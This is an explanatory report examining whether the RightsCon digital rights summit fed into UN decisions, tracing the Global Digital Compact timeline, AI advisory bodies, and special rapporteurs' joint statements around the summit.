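# RightsCon and United Nations digital governance, including the Global Digital Compact

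## What is RightsCon, and how can a conference feed into UN decisions?

RightsCon is a summit on human rights and technology run by Access Now, a digital rights organisation that also campaigns, makes small grants and helps activists with digital security. It has taken place in most years since 2011, moving from city to city. Activists, company staff, officials, journalists and researchers meet for several days to discuss subjects such as internet shutdowns, surveillance, online hate and artificial intelligence. Some attendees work for the United Nations or hold UN appointments.

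The UN has meanwhile taken up many of the same issues. In September 2024 its member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance, which called for an expert panel on AI and a recurring global meeting on how to govern it. Whether RightsCon feeds into UN decisions depends on whether its discussions affected the text that governments agreed. The large overlap in subjects and people isn't enough to show that they did.

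### The summit and its programme

RightsCon began as the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference, held in San Francisco on 25 and 26 October 2011. Entrepreneurs, engineers and activists attended, along with speakers from companies and governments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference* (2011). RightsCon's own history puts attendance at just over 400. Later editions were held in Rio de Janeiro, Manila, Brussels, Toronto and Tunis, online from 2020 to 2022, in San José, Costa Rica, in 2023, and in Taipei in 2025. There was no summit in 2024. The 2026 edition, planned for Lusaka in May, did not take place because Zambia's government "effectively cancelled" it, according to RightsCon (2026).

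Most of the programme comes from an open call for proposals. For 2026, each person could propose up to two sessions, in any of 18 categories. Access Now's staff first check the proposals for quality, and a Program Committee of outside experts then reviews those that pass. Under the RightsCon guidelines, the committee assesses whether a proposal is relevant, actionable, original, diverse and participatory.

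Proposing and selecting RightsCon sessions takes months. *The Call for Proposals for RightsCon 2026 is now open!* (Abraham and Marquez Garrido, 2025) gave a deadline of 19 September 2025 and promised decisions in late December, for a summit starting on 5 May. UN consultations can move much faster. According to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page, on 2 May 2023 the ambassadors leading the talks sent out questions for a meeting on human rights online, and they held the meeting on 8 May. With a timetable like the one for 2026, nobody could have designed a RightsCon session around those questions. Access Now planned more "curated spaces" for fast-moving issues in 2026, which might have eased the problem.

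A session's format also affects how well it suits gathering input. A dialogue has two or three speakers and an audience of 50 to 100. A roundtable seats 15 to 30 people for an hour, and the RightsCon programme says its purpose is to "consult and collect input from participants on a project, practice or policy". A private meeting is closed, with 10 to 20 invited people. Either of the two smaller formats would suit a UN official who wanted comments on a draft, and the private meeting is the least likely to leave a public record.

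### How many people come from the UN?

RightsCon's outcomes report for San José lists 8,332 participants and 638 sessions, though its figures for in-person and online attendance (2,871 and 5,466) add up to five more participants. For Taipei, RightsCon reported 5,689 participants and 543 sessions. The drop in participants was entirely online, as in-person attendance rose 13% to 3,249. The organisers deliberately cut the programme after about two thirds of respondents to their 2023 survey found it too big to navigate.

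Civil society made up about half of RightsCon participants in San José in 2023 and 56% in Taipei in 2025. Governments made up 5.1% in 2023 and 4.9% in 2025. Intergovernmental institutions made up 3.1% in both years, or about 258 people in 2023 and 176 in 2025.

Those two numbers are rough, but they are the closest available estimates of how many UN people took part in RightsCon. "Intergovernmental" also covers bodies outside the UN, such as the Council of Europe or the OECD, and neither outcomes report breaks the category down. If the shares apply to all participants, they include people who only joined online. The numbers may also miss a few independent UN experts, who often have university jobs and could have registered as academics. Overall, the UN's presence was probably below 258 and 176, respectively. That is enough people for a useful conversation, but attendance figures don't show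 what they did with it afterwards.

### Access Now's standing at the UN

Access Now has a formal status at the UN, which is easy to mistake for a status held by RightsCon. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the main UN body with a formal system for admitting non-governmental organisations, granted Access Now "special consultative status" on 25 July 2016. Access Now was one of 188 organisations in ECOSOC's *Applications for consultative status and requests for reclassification received from non-governmental organizations* (2016).

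Access Now's UN accreditation took three years. A committee of member states vets applicants, so governments decide which of their critics gain access. According to Access Now's *Strengthening our engagement at the U.N.*, the organisation applied in 2013, and the committee deferred its case four times. Access Now answered 18 written questions before the committee recommended it. It adds that the committee blocked 35 of 37 other groups the same day.

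Accreditation is useful but limited. Under ECOSOC's rules (1996), an organisation with special status may observe public meetings of the Council and its subsidiary bodies, and the UN will circulate its written statements in full if they are no longer than 500 words, or 2,000 for organisations with the higher "general" status. *Working with ECOSOC* (2018), a UN guide for NGOs, also lists side events, entry to UN premises and chances to "network and lobby". In Geneva, accredited groups can also address the Human Rights Council, according to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR). Under ECOSOC's rules, NGOs' active participation in international conferences convened by the UN is welcome but "does not entail a negotiating role".

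All of this belongs to Access Now as an organisation, not to the summit. When Access Now's staff speak in New York or Geneva, they are lobbying, and they could do that even if RightsCon had never existed.

### Who does what at the UN

Member states negotiate and adopt UN agreements. For the Compact, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators in October 2022, and those of Sweden and Zambia a year later. Co-facilitators call the meetings, set the questions and write the drafts. Sweden's Anna Karin Eneström and Zambia's Chola Milambo issued the first full text, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2024), they told governments that it drew on an earlier outline and on spoken and written inputs from that February and March. Those inputs were the most direct way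 for outsiders to influence the draft.

UN officials also took part in the process, with less power over the text than the negotiators. The office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy) supported the process and ran a public call for written views, open until 30 April 2023. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies succeeded the Envoy's office in 2025. The Secretary-General published a policy brief with his own proposals in May 2023. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a detailed tracker of the process, lists an advisory body on AI among them. He could create that body without waiting for the Compact, and he set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It gave its final report in September 2024.

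The UN human rights office in Geneva (OHCHR) has an advisory role. The policy brief proposed that it run a service giving guidance on human rights and technology, and the zero draft kept the idea. Special rapporteurs, by contrast, are unpaid independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on a single right or theme. Their statements do not commit the UN as a whole.

So it matters a good deal what UN role the listener has. A co-facilitator who hears a good argument can put it into a draft, while a special rapporteur can only put it in a report, which governments may ignore.

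### Five ways a conference could matter

The most straightforward way for RightsCon to feed into UN decisions would be a **formal consultation** at the summit, in which a UN body convenes or recognises a session and puts the results on its record. The Secretary-General's office consulted civil society on the Compact in an online meeting on 3 February 2023. The UN includes the date in its official account of the process, and the Datasphere Initiative's *Global Digital Compact Consultations* (2023) reports what the Initiative's speaker told the meeting about data governance. Similar evidence for RightsCon would be a UN notice naming the session and preferably a published summary of what people said.

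Failing that, the organisers of an ordinary session could write up its conclusions and send them to the UN as a **written submission**. A document in the UN's files that names the session would prove delivery. Proving influence would also require a passage in a later draft that follows the submission and was missing from the earlier one. Access Now's own papers don't count merely because Access Now also runs the summit. In February 2025, for instance, it lobbied the UN by sending its views on the planned AI panel and dialogue and suggesting that both take part in RightsCon (Access Now, 2025).

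Another route is **informal listening**, where officials sit in on sessions, talk in corridors and go home better informed. This is probably the most common route and certainly the hardest to document. Attendance shows only that an official had the opportunity to listen. Better evidence would be the official's own account of having changed a position, or a UN report that credits the discussion. Private meetings leave few records, so a lack of evidence is only weak evidence that nothing happened, but it is no reason to assume that something did. *Decentralizing diplomacy*, a RightsCon essay on why Access Now convenes people, argues that conversations build networks but are not enough on their own to drive action.

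**Public statements timed to the summit** are much easier to find, because they are dated and signed. UN experts have regularly issued one at RightsCon since 2019. But they mostly use these statements to reach an audience through the summit, rather than to bring ideas from it into the UN. A statement would count as input to a UN decision if a later resolution, report or draft cited it or used its wording.

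The slowest route is through **coalitions** that form at RightsCon and lobby governments later. #KeepItOn, a network against internet shutdowns that now has more than 220 member organisations, formed at the 2016 summit. #WhyID, on digital identity schemes, came out of a closed-door session in Tunis in 2019. Showing that RightsCon influenced a text this way requires separate evidence that the coalition began at the summit, that it lobbied on that text, and that the text changed as it had asked. A coalition linked to RightsCon may not have begun there. According to the outcomes report for San José, many of the coalitions and launches at that summit had started before the event.

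The last link is the easiest to overstate. The Secretary-General's policy brief asked governments to avoid blanket internet shutdowns, which is exactly what #KeepItOn campaigns for. But many other people wanted the same thing, so without a submission or a drafter's testimony, the match doesn't show that the 2016 summit influenced the brief.

### The Compact's calendar and RightsCon's

Timing rules some of these routes out before anyone looks for documents. The steps towards the Compact, as the United Nations and Digital Watch date them, fit around the summits like this:

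| Date | The Compact | RightsCon |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Secretary-General proposes a Compact in his report *Our Common Agenda* | |
| 2022 | | Online summit, more than 9,300 participants |
| October 2022 | Rwanda and Sweden become co-facilitators | |
| 30 January to 25 May 2023 | Opening consultations and six thematic meetings, including human rights (8 May) and AI (25 May) | |
| 30 April 2023 | Tech Envoy's call for written input closes | |
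| May 2023 | Secretary-General publishes his policy brief | |
| 5–8 June 2023 | | San José and online |
| 14 June 2023 | Last two thematic meetings | |
| September 2023 | Co-facilitators publish an issues paper on what they heard | |
| October 2023 | Zambia takes Rwanda's place beside Sweden | |
| February to March 2024 | New consultations; written comments close on 8 March | No summit in 2024 |
| 1 April 2024 | Zero draft | |
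| April to August 2024 | Negotiations, with four online sessions for stakeholders | |
| 22 September 2024 | Member states adopt the Compact | |
| February 2025 | | Taipei and online |

San José was the only RightsCon summit held between the appointment of the co-facilitators and the adoption of the Compact. By then, the Tech Envoy's call for written input had been closed for five weeks, and the meetings on human rights and AI, the two subjects closest to RightsCon's own, were over. The two remaining meetings dealt with the "digital commons" and the UN's development goals. Participants could still have taken their conclusions to the co-facilitators that month or submitted them in the written comments of early 2024, but the second option would have required someone to follow up eight or nine months later. No RightsCon took place while governments negotiated the wording.

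In 2023, a group could put its views on the Compact to the co-facilitators without travelling to RightsCon in Costa Rica. That year's thematic meetings were open to all member states and all stakeholders, as a speaker explained in a transcript from the Internet Governance Forum (2024), the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy, and stakeholders could sign up to take part remotely.

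## What did RightsCon contribute to the Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI bodies?

At a UN consultation on the Compact on 3 February 2023, Laura O'Brien of Access Now asked governments to consider how technology affects the climate crisis, according to Access Now's *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact* (2023). She then made a modest remark about the coming RightsCon summit, which she mentioned because climate would be a main theme there. She called it "a waypoint on the path toward the Summit of the Future", the UN meeting where states would adopt the Compact.

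Access Now's general counsel, Peter Micek, then listed seven points he wanted the co-facilitators to clarify. One was how they would coordinate with events that already attracted civil society, and he named RightsCon, the meetings of the Internet Governance Forum, and the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on the information society. He didn't ask the co-facilitators to hold a consultation at RightsCon, but Access Now and others asked the Tech Envoy for something similar in May, less than two weeks before the summit.

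There is no public record of a formal UN consultation on the Compact in San José, and the United Nations timeline of the process doesn't mention RightsCon. The Secretary-General's policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), mentions it only in an annex, in a list of "other multi-stakeholder platforms". In the brief, he proposed a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the Compact, and suggested that existing forums, including many of those in the annex, could help put the agreement into practice. He therefore saw a possible role for events like RightsCon after the negotiations, but this was not a request for their views on what the Compact should contain.

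### The online session in 2022

RightsCon's clearest link to the Compact came a year before the San José summit. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, planned a public session called "Have your say: Providing inputs for the Global Digital Compact" for 7 June 2022, during that year's online summit. The Web Foundation and the Tech Envoy's office were co-organisers. APC (2022) described the one-hour session as a chance for governments, companies, civil society and others in the RightsCon community to provide input.

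The session took place early enough that participants could have raised subjects before governments had settled on an agenda. The Tech Envoy's office had opened its online call for views four weeks earlier, on 10 May, as an email from the United Nations shows. There were no co-facilitators or draft yet. But the office was between leaders. The UN appointed Amandeep Singh Gill as Tech Envoy on 10 June, three days after the session, according to *Mainstreaming the citizen dimension into the Global Digital Compact* (Nwakanma, 2022).

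A session like this could easily have counted as a consultation. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact how to engage guide* encouraged anyone to hold one, in any format, as long as the aim was to produce and submit input. But it isn't clear that anybody submitted the results of this session. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists more than 170 papers, and no entry names RightsCon or Access Now. Some of the session's points may have reached the UN through its online form, or in the paper that APC filed in its own name in April 2023.

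A month after the session, the Tech Envoy's office reported on its preparations in the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2022). It said that civil society partners had organised several consultations with its support, which may include the one at RightsCon. It named only one, at a telecommunications conference in Kigali. So a UN office helped organise a RightsCon session specifically to gather input, but there is no public evidence of what the office did with it.

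### Why civil society wanted a meeting in San José

By May 2023, many civil society groups felt they were losing their chance to speak to the co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda. The co-facilitators had set aside six hours for each thematic meeting, but had warned that some might finish early (Eneström and Gatete, 2023). On 2 May they cut the remaining meetings to three hours, starting with the 8 May meeting on human rights online.

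The cut affected civil society more than other participants because civil society groups had mostly spoken in the last part of earlier meetings, often around the four-hour mark. A three-hour meeting could end before their turn. In APC's *Civil Society Participation in the United Nations Global Digital Compact Process* (2023), 35 organisations complained to the co-facilitators on 24 May that many groups, including some with confirmed speaking slots, hadn't been able to speak on 8 May.

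Access Now was a signatory and may have been one of the groups that lost their slots. Its *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact* (2023), for 8 May, has a footnote saying that nobody delivered it orally, but gives no reason. Marwa Fatafta was due to call for action against internet shutdowns and abusive surveillance, and for more transparency in how platforms moderate content.

The co-facilitators had a reasonable case for shorter meetings, since the first three hadn't needed a full day. But they could have shortened the meetings without silencing civil society by mixing the order of speakers. Civil society groups could still submit written statements, though they considered this a poor substitute, especially if the UN didn't publish the statements or include them in its summaries.

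The signatories asked for clear criteria for the speaking order, time reserved for civil society in each meeting, a summary after each meeting and publication of all written statements. They also urged the Tech Envoy to keep consulting civil society and called RightsCon "a fruitful opportunity" to do so. This was the most direct request for UN engagement on the Compact at the summit, but it came only 12 days before the opening, far too late to propose a session through the normal programme. A private meeting or an addition to an existing session would have been more realistic.

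The co-facilitators don't seem to have replied publicly. In August, the FOC Advisory Network's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) said civil society had held follow-up conversations with one of them. The network, which advises the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, was still concerned about "the lack of public accountability and transparency".

Some later changes resembled what the groups had asked for. According to a speaker at the Internet Governance Forum, the co-facilitators circulated a letter in September 2023 summarising what they had heard, though this was one summary for the whole series. In 2024 they held separate sessions for stakeholders. The four online ones between April and August were scheduled to last six and a half hours in total, barely more than the time originally planned for a single thematic meeting. It isn't clear whether the complaint influenced either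 change.

### What happened in San José?

Access Now's *Free press passes for RightsCon Costa Rica (June 5-8, 2023)* (2023) listed Gill as a confirmed speaker. This is good evidence that he planned to attend, but it doesn't show that he spoke, that the Compact was his subject or that he collected anyone's views.

The Compact doesn't seem to have been a major topic for the groups following it most closely. APC (2023) listed about 60 sessions involving its staff, members and partners. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI at 2023 RightsCon* (2023) together listed nine more. None of these sessions had the Compact in its title.

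Those schedules cover only about a tenth of the summit, and some of the sessions probably touched on the Compact. One was a training on countering internet fragmentation, a closely related topic. But all three organisations had submitted papers on the Compact in April, ECNL jointly with a sister organisation. If the UN had held a large open consultation in San José, I'd expect at least one of them to have advertised it.

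The Freedom Online Coalition's (2023) summaries of four sessions mention the Summit of the Future only in passing. At a meeting of the coalition's task force on internet shutdowns, participants named the summit as one of several upcoming dates they could use for advocacy. They were planning how to lobby the UN later, rather than giving input to a UN official at the meeting.

Private meetings are harder to rule out. RightsCon's page for prospective speakers, *Join our Network*, offered "opportunities to set up closed-door consultations with relevant stakeholders". Gill or his staff could have held one on the Compact without leaving any public trace. It might have informed them, but other participants in the UN process could not have seen or challenged what they heard.

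Participants also couldn't have used RightsCon to work out answers to the questions for the two remaining thematic meetings, because the co-facilitators sent those questions out on 9 June, the day after the summit ended. Participants had, however, known the general topics for months.

### Two consultations that left a record

Earlier that year, other groups had placed the results of a meeting in the UN's files. On 15 and 16 February 2023, the governments of Mexico and Germany held a consultation for the Americas in Mexico City. Coding Rights, a group that took part, said one of the formal objectives was to develop "actionable inputs regarding digital inclusion" for the Compact.

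Gill spoke at the beginning and end of the Mexico City meeting. In between, participants heard panels on connectivity and inclusion, then split into working groups to discuss set questions. The organisers wrote up the discussions in a long report, which the United Nations put on its website and listed among the April submissions. Participants recommended, among other things, that people have the option of staying offline, with non-digital ways to reach essential services, and that regulators make room for internet networks run by local communities.

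The women's rights consultation of 6 March was much smaller. UN Women, the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), two other organisations and the governments of Spain, Finland and Mexico hosted it, and the Tech Envoy took part. Eighty participants in eight groups discussed three questions, including what a feminist Compact based on human rights would look like. On 28 April, two days before the deadline, the organisers sent Gill's office a summary of the main points and recommendations, titled *Submission to the Office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on technology* (UN Women, Equality Now and AUDRi, 2023).

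RightsCon could have hosted a similar consultation. Eighty people is a normal audience for one of its dialogues, and many of the relevant people were already coming. APC and Coding Rights both had speakers on a panel in Mexico City and were on the RightsCon programme in San José four months later. The difference was that the organisers of the two consultations asked questions about the Compact, wrote down the answers and submitted them on time.

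The participants' views therefore reached the UN, though that doesn't show that the drafters used them.

### Did Access Now get what it asked for?

O'Brien had made three main requests in February 2023. She wanted "do no harm" to be a first principle of developing and governing technology. She asked for a key role for human rights due diligence, which means checking for harm to people's rights, trying to prevent it and dealing with any that occurs. She also wanted companies to be more transparent and accountable across borders.

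In the Compact, states recognised "the need to identify and mitigate risks" and to ensure human oversight of technology. They didn't adopt "do no harm" as a first principle, which would have been stronger, because a company could reduce a risk and still cause a good deal of harm. The Compact also excludes the military domain, which includes some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

Due diligence is the closest match. In the Compact, states committed to safeguards against harm to human rights, including through due diligence, and called on technology companies to carry it out throughout a product's life. On transparency, they called on companies to develop accountability frameworks and publish auditable reports. These calls on companies are requests, and the Compact sets no penalty for ignoring them.

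Access Now was only one of several possible sources of this wording. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights already included due diligence, and by July 2022 the UN human rights office was coordinating guidance on it for new technologies. The three requests also cannot have come from the San José summit, because Access Now made them four months earlier.

Access Now also asked for more than states agreed to. In September 2024, Access Now and ECNL's *Joint Recommendations & Resources for the United Nations Global Digital Compact* called for due diligence by companies and all public authorities, including every UN body. It also called for assessments of digital systems to always involve meaningful consultation with civil society. After states adopted the Compact, a group of organisations welcomed its use of human rights law but asked for "greater, concrete commitments",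 according to ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*.

### The Advisory Body on AI

RightsCon had even less opportunity to influence the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. No RightsCon summit took place while the body was active, from October 2023 to September 2024, so the body could not have held a consultation at one.

The San José summit took place the month after the Secretary-General proposed the Advisory Body and before the Tech Envoy invited nominations, which were open from 4 to 31 August. Participants could have used the summit to discuss who should sit on the body or what it should do.

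Some sessions in San José discussed how the UN should deal with AI. A Freedom Online Coalition panel on repressive uses of AI concluded that a UN special rapporteur on the subject would be of significant benefit. A rapporteur would be one person rather than a group of experts like the Secretary-General's Advisory Body, so the panel's conclusion doesn't suggest that San José influenced that body's design.

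A session run by ECNL and Access Now is a more plausible link. They held it online on 8 June, by invitation only, to gather views for a civil society "manifesto for meaningful engagement in AI". The Tech Envoy later called for papers to inform the Advisory Body, and ECNL sent *Our vision for global AI governance*. ECNL urged the Advisory Body to prioritise and properly fund engagement with civil society and affected communities, and recommended human rights impact assessments and guidelines on what AI developers should disclose.

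ECNL may well have used what it heard at RightsCon when it wrote that paper. However, in its public summary, ECNL credits its experience of protecting civic space and doesn't mention the session. It had also been working on engagement before the summit. The call for papers was also open to experts from industry, governments, civil society and universities, so the Advisory Body could have heard from RightsCon's participants even if the summit hadn't taken place.

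### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Compact, states agreed to create a Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, but they left most of the details for later. The timing was better this time, as the UN held an online consultation on both on 18 February 2025, the week before RightsCon opened in Taipei.

At the consultation, O'Brien asked for a panel that was independent of political influence and drew on people from under-represented groups, according to Access Now's *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact* (2025). She wanted the panel to summarise research rather than recommend policies, and to seek formal input from all stakeholders while preparing its reports. She also wanted the Global Dialogue to feed into the Internet Governance Forum instead of competing with it. This was Access Now's own lobbying, and it could not have come from discussions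 at the Taipei summit, which hadn't started.

The better evidence for RightsCon's contribution comes from a roundtable held there. The roundtable's organisers later proposed a session for the June 2025 Internet Governance Forum in Norway, on how civil society could engage with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They said it would build on "discussions from RightsCon 2025" and on earlier lobbying by ECNL and Global Partners Digital. They also said they had chosen a roundtable because the format had worked well at RightsCon.

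This is the clearest documented case of a RightsCon discussion carrying over into a UN meeting on AI. The organisers themselves linked the two, and their planned speakers included two government representatives. They hoped to produce recommendations to inform "future UN deliberations".

But the Internet Governance Forum doesn't make decisions for the UN. The General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, after negotiations between governments. The proposal for the Norway session doesn't identify any idea from Taipei that reached the negotiators. The session also came rather late to influence the design, since the organisers expected the UN to finalise the terms soon.

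The General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. RightsCon's Lusaka summit, planned for two months earlier, would have given civil society groups time to agree on what to say in Geneva and submit it.

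## How have the UN human rights office and special rapporteurs used RightsCon?

The UN's special rapporteurs have used RightsCon far more visibly than the Compact's negotiators have. Between 2019 and 2026, groups of rapporteurs issued six joint statements around the summit. These are good evidence of what the experts wanted from governments and companies. At least three came out before that year's summit was due to start, so the statements are poor evidence that the experts learned anything at RightsCon.

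### The statements from 2019 to 2022

Three special rapporteurs issued the first statement on 13 June 2019, during RightsCon in Tunis. They were David Kaye (freedom of expression), Michel Forst (human rights defenders) and Clément Voule (peaceful assembly and association). They wanted human rights built into the design of digital technology, and told governments and companies not to use it to restrict freedoms or target activists. The text on Freedex (2019), a website for Kaye's UN work, also mentioned a report on assembly and association in the digital age that Voule was due to present to the Human Rights Council.

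For the online summit in 2020, Kaye and Voule signed a joint statement with four other rapporteurs: Tendayi Achiume (racism), Agnes Callamard (unlawful killings), Mary Lawlor (human rights defenders) and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin (counter-terrorism). The six warned that governments were using the pandemic to close down digital spaces, and called for more scrutiny of the gap between states' promises and their conduct, according to Access Now's *U.N. Special Rapporteurs warn of closing digital space amid COVID-19*. RightsCon (2021) listed the statement among the summit's milestones.

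The 2021 statement came out on 4 June, three days before that year's summit. Access Now (2021) counted nine experts, but one was a five-person working group on business and human rights, so 13 people signed. Ní Aoláin, Voule and Lawlor signed again. The newcomers were Irene Khan (freedom of expression), Olivier De Schutter (extreme poverty), David Boyd (environment), Gerard Quinn (disability) and Tlaleng Mofokeng (health). The experts' main demand was that governments make digital rights a top priority in the pandemic recovery. They also told companies to stop supplying governments with spyware and facial recognition tools that put activists at risk (UN News, *‘Digital rights’ key to inclusive post-pandemic recovery*).

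In 2022, five rapporteurs issued their statement at the end of the summit, so it could have drawn on what they heard in sessions. Writing about war and humanitarian crises, they stressed the need for accountability under international law for abuses such as internet shutdowns and attacks on communications networks. They also asked aid organisations to consider the human rights risks of requiring biometric data from people who need help.

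None of these statements is binding, so their value depends on whether later reports or resolutions use them. Laura O'Brien of Access Now said in the organization's *Digital platforms and tools play an integral and growing role in crises* (2022) that joint efforts like the 2022 statement "remobilize political will at the U.N. and beyond". That may be true, but Access Now has an interest in saying so, and it gave no example of a government that had changed its position.

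### Red lines on AI in 2023

The San José statement was the first to deal with AI at length. The UN human rights office announced it in *New and emerging technologies need urgent oversight and robust transparency* on 2 June 2023, three days before the summit. The best-known signatory was probably Ní Aoláin, the only one named in UN News' *Regulation essential to curb AI for surveillance, disinformation*.

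The experts' strongest demand was for "urgent and strict regulatory red lines" on technologies that claim to recognise a person's emotions or gender. They thought governments should avoid any technology that regulation couldn't make compatible with human rights. This goes well beyond asking companies to assess their products carefully, since a company could do that with an emotion recognition system and still sell it.

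They asked for rules on generative AI that would alert people to synthetic media and inform the public about models and their training data. They worried that a small group of companies and investors was driving development without properly checking for harm or consulting the people affected. They also pointed out that content moderators often work in exploitative conditions.

The experts condemned the use of spyware against journalists and human rights defenders in the name of national security. They urged restraint in targeted surveillance and large-scale collection of sensitive data during humanitarian crises until people understood the risks and strong data protection was in place. They also wanted to protect access to virtual private networks and end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

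UN experts had already recommended some of this before RightsCon met in San José. Three months earlier, Ní Aoláin (2023), in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies*, had called for a moratorium on transfers of surveillance technology and proposed a template for regulating its use worldwide. The statement usefully brought this kind of work to a new audience.

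### Did the statement influence resolution 53/29?

Six weeks after the statement, on 14 July 2023, the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29 without a vote. The Council's session had opened on 19 June, 11 days after the San José summit ended, so delegates had time to read the experts' demands. The text of UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) covers some of the same ground:

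| Subject | The experts, 2 June | The Council, 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion and gender recognition | Draw urgent red lines | No mention, though some uses of AI pose an "unacceptable risk" |
| Training data | Inform the public about it | Ensure it is accurate and representative, and audit it for bias |
| Synthetic media | Alert people when they encounter it | Photorealistic synthetic images can pose serious risks |
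| Spyware | Stop abuses against journalists and defenders | No mention |
| Encryption | Protect it | No mention |
| Due diligence | AI developers do too little | States and companies should carry it out |

The two texts agree on broad principles, but the resolution omits the experts' most distinctive demands. Even the phrase "unacceptable risk" appears only in the preamble, which gives background, and not in the numbered paragraphs that contain the states' requests.

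The shared ideas could also have reached the negotiators in other ways. Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea led the talks. The campaign group Global Partners Digital said in *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023) that it had sent informal written comments. It and ARTICLE 19 had pushed for a halt or ban on AI systems incompatible with human rights law, as the UN human rights office had recommended in 2021. States settled for the "unacceptable risk" wording.

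The resolution cites earlier resolutions and reports by the human rights office, but it doesn't cite RightsCon or the experts' statement. The statement may have encouraged some delegates to hold out for stronger wording, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

In the resolution, states did ask the human rights office to map, in an official report, what various UN human rights bodies, including the rapporteurs, had recommended on new technologies. Scott Campbell, a senior official from the office, presented the results to the Council in July 2024, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). Rapporteurs' recommendations were eligible whether or not they were connected to RightsCon.

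### From AI in general to surveillance in 2026

There doesn't seem to have been a joint statement for the Taipei summit in 2025. The next one came in late April 2026, about a week before the Lusaka summit was due to open. Its signatories included the rapporteurs on assembly and association, counter-terrorism, human rights defenders and privacy, according to CADE's *UN experts warn of digital surveillance risks to human rights*.

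This time the experts concentrated on surveillance, and treated AI mainly as something that makes it cheaper, faster and more extensive. They were especially concerned about "chilling effects", where the mere threat of being watched can lead people to avoid protests or keep their opinions to themselves. JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies* (2026) quotes the experts as saying it is "increasingly hard to know" when surveillance tools are operating and who controls them.

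Their demands also dealt more with law and institutions. They wanted clear limits on surveillance, independent oversight, AI rules that get stricter as the risks increase, and human rights assessments throughout a technology's life. They repeated the 2023 call for governments to restrict high-risk technologies that can't meet human rights standards. Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse* reported that they also raised the possibility of a binding international framework on surveillance technology. Such a framework would go much further than a statement, but states would have to negotiate it, including those that use the technology against their critics.

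A report by Gina Romero, the rapporteur on assembly and association, probably explains much of the change. It was published on 21 April, days before the joint statement. Romero worked with the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray and drew on testimonies from 152 activists, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. She also called for binding international standards and strict prohibitions on highly invasive spyware and predictive policing, as summarised in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* (2026). The summit would have been a place to publicise this research.

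Romero presented her report to the Council on 23 June (Ghosh, 2026, *On the State's Radar*). The Lusaka summit had not taken place, but campaigners could still use the report at the Council. Their joint statement, LRWC's *Chilling effects of digital surveillance* (2026), cited it and called for a binding international instrument.

### A rapporteur's session that fed into a report

Rapporteurs' reports that name RightsCon among their consultations are hard to find. The best-documented case of a RightsCon session contributing to a report is Khan's 2022 work on disinformation in war.

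Khan planned to present a report to the General Assembly that October. She invited governments, companies, journalists, scholars and civil society to answer a set of questions in writing by 11 July, according to *Call for submissions* (2022), a notice from the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI). On 8 June, she held an online discussion on the report's subject at RightsCon.

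Participants discussed false information and internet shutdowns in conflicts, including those in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Myanmar. At Khan's invitation, Joel Ruet, president of the think tank The Bridge Tank, talked about Russia's actions in Mali. The think tank published an account of the session, *Conflict and disinformation* (2022). Two days after the session, at the end of the summit, Khan's fellow rapporteurs promised to keep documenting technology's effects on human rights for their upcoming reports.

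Khan's finished report, *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression during armed conflicts* (2022), is dated 12 August. It cites an investigation into hate speech on Facebook that came out on 9 June, the day after the RightsCon session, so she was still working on the report when she met the participants and could have used what they told her. She presented it to a General Assembly committee on 14 October, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Presents Report on Disinformation and Freedom of Opinion* (2022).

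Khan wrote that the report had benefited from "consultations and written submissions", but she didn't name RightsCon. The session was very likely one of those consultations, given its subject and timing. It's much less clear what the session changed in the report. The report covers Ukraine, Ethiopia and Myanmar, but almost any report on disinformation in war that year would have covered them.

Her next report to the General Assembly, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2023), examined disinformation that targets women and people who don't conform to gender norms. It listed her consultations more specifically. Khan thanked APC for helping to organise consultations in Bangkok, Addis Ababa and Beirut, and online for Latin America, and also reported meeting NGOs during the Council's June session. More than 50 governments, companies, organisations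 and experts sent written contributions. The list doesn't include RightsCon, which took place in San José that June, so Khan probably didn't consult people there for this report.

Ní Aoláin's 2023 report similarly doesn't include RightsCon in its account of the year's activities, even though she had signed the statements for 2020 and 2021. It does describe a workshop in Malaga in May 2022, where civil society representatives from 43 countries produced a document for a UN conference on counter-terrorism.

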